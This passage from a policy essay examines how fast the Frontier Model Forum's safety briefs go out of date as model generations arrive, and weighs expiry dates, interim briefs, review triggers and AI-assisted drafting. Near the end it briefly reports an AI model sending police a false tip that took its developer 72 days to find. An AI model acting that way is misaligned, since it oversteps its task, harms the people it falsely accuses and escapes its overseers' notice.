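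The FMF tends to publish a new text instead of revising an old one. It published a brief on thresholds in February 2025 and a technical report on risk categories and thresholds that June. In June 2026 it published a brief on security for AI agents, nearly two years after the one on basic security. Adding a text is quicker because nobody has to reopen the old one. But an engineer at an AI developer who finds two texts on thresholds has to work out whether the later one replaces the earlier one or adds to it.

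### How many generations behind?

A simple calculation shows how far behind a text is when it comes out:

generations behind = drafting time ÷ time between model generations.

The table uses three intervals. The shortest, 2.5 months, is roughly the gap between OpenAI's two Astra models. The FMF does not publish its drafting times, so the six-month figure for a brief is a guess.

| Drafting time | New generation every 2.5 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
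|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a quick interim note) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 months (a guess for an FMF brief) | 2.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 months (the EU code of practice) | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 60 months (one of CCPS's slower books) | 24 | 10 | 5 |

CCPS's drafting method would be far too slow for detailed advice about particular models, even if a real advance came only once a year. A brief that takes six months to write would be tolerable at the slower rates of advance, but at the fastest rate, developers would already have replaced the models twice by the time it came out.

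After publication, the text becomes more outdated until someone revises it. Suppose the FMF takes six months to write a brief and revises it after two years. With a new generation every 2.5 months, the brief is 12 generations behind just before the revision (30 months ÷ 2.5). Halving the drafting time would reduce the gap to 10.8 generations, while revising the brief every year instead would reduce it to 7.2, an improvement four times as large.

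The calculation treats every model generation as equally important, but the comparison of Google's models shows they are not. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of working than for judging a particular brief. Slower development would also help guidance keep up, but Anthropic's six-week training delay was only a little over half of OpenAI's 75 days, and other developers did not have to copy it.

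### Ways to speed up guidance

Authors can leave out the numbers that will go out of date soonest. Suppose a brief recommended extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on its low-effort setting and 62.7% on its highest, so a developer could have decided whether the safeguards applied by choosing which setting to test. A principle, such as testing every model with the strongest settings and software its users could have, would avoid this problem and still make sense next year. Six companies could probably agree on it quickly, partly because each could interpret it differently. That room for interpretation would also make it harder for an inspector to prove a violation, or for a careful developer to know that it had done enough.

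Expiry dates would deal more directly with the lack of revisions. If FMF briefs lapsed after 12 months, members would have had to renew, rewrite or drop the 2024 security brief by July 2025. Reviewing all 23 texts every year would mean about two reviews a month, on top of the one new text a month that the FMF published in early 2026. Many reviews could be short, but each would let members reopen an old compromise, and a member that disliked a brief could try to block its renewal.

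Expiry would also leave a developer's legal duties unclear if the developer had promised in its California safety framework to follow a brief that then lapsed. The FMF could keep old briefs in force until it replaced them, which would settle those duties but remove much of the pressure to write replacements.

Interim briefs take less effort to produce. CCPS's monograph on outsourcing came out before the full book, and the FMF could likewise publish two pages of advice within weeks of a new discovery. Fewer experts would have time to check these briefs, and companies might endorse the text only because it was temporary. A court or regulator would then have good reason to doubt that a brief reflected industry consensus. That doubt is acceptable for a warning about a new jailbreak, but less acceptable for a threshold used to decide whether a company may release a model.

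The FMF could also agree in advance on events that would trigger a review, such as a large jump in a test score or a serious incident. The chemical industry has shown that an event can get a slow organisation to act. The American association that had let Responsible Care become outdated began work on its Security Code in September 2001, the month of the terrorist attacks, and had a code in 2002. But it took a catastrophe to start that work, and a review triggered by a test score would have to start without one.

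The members would have to agree on how large a jump counts. The developer of the new model would know about it first and might not want to tell its competitors before release. Companies trying to comply would also face duties that could change at any time. A grace period would help, but a three-month grace period would be longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's models.

AI could shorten drafting by comparing members' published frameworks, finding contradictions between old briefs and preparing a first draft. Process engineers have started using AI for similar work. At CCPS's 2025 conference on big data, speakers described AI tools for hazard studies but stressed the need for human judgement in decisions.

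The time AI could save depends on how much of the delay comes from writing. If a brief takes two months to write and four to review and agree, using AI to cut the writing to a week would still leave a total of more than four months. At the fastest rate in the table, the lag would fall from 2.4 generations to about 1.7. AI could also summarise reviewers' comments, but it cannot accept a costly safeguard on a company's behalf. Members would also be drafting rules for models that some of them make, using those same models, so they would need to disclose this and have people from outside the companies check the text. Courts would probably give little weight to a consensus document that the companies' experts had barely read.

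Expiry dates look like the best choice for the FMF. They make revision more frequent, which matters more than faster drafting, and they do not require members to agree beforehand on what counts as a dangerous advance. The FMF would still need interim briefs for anything that cannot wait a year.

### Advice that ages slowly

Some advice does not need to change this quickly. According to AIChE's summary of the 2007 framework, companies should put more effort into their greatest hazards, because treating every hazard with the same intensity wastes limited resources. That still applies to chemical plants, and it is a sensible way for an AI developer to decide which models to test hardest.

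Advice on managing change also lasts. T2 apparently did not reassess its process when it made its batches larger, and an AI developer can make a similar mistake without training a new model. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model's best score rose by 37 points when the software around it handled its memory differently. Advice to test again after changing the software around a model would have been good in 2023 and will probably still be good in 2030.

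Similarly, a developer should know who must hear about an incident and how soon, whichever model caused it. The FMF's brief on reporting incidents will therefore probably outlast its July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools. But the practical details will change. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to police, about as long as the gap between two OpenAI models. Developers will need quicker ways to search their logs as they run more agents.

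Long-lasting advice is often general, like the advice on adequate resources that did not stop BP's budget cuts. AI developers also need some specific instructions, and those go out of date.

The FMF could split its guidance into a short core text and annexes with expiry dates. The core text would cover reporting, managing change and responsibility, and could stay in place for several years, giving members time to agree on firm wording and lawmakers something stable to cite. The annexes would hold the current tests, settings and thresholds. The Security Code has developed in roughly this way. Its 2021 version kept the basic steps of assessing risks and choosing measures but gave cyber threats more space. However, FMF members might move every expensive requirement into an annex because annexes would be easier to change. A law that referred only to the core text would then miss the requirements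 that cost developers the most.
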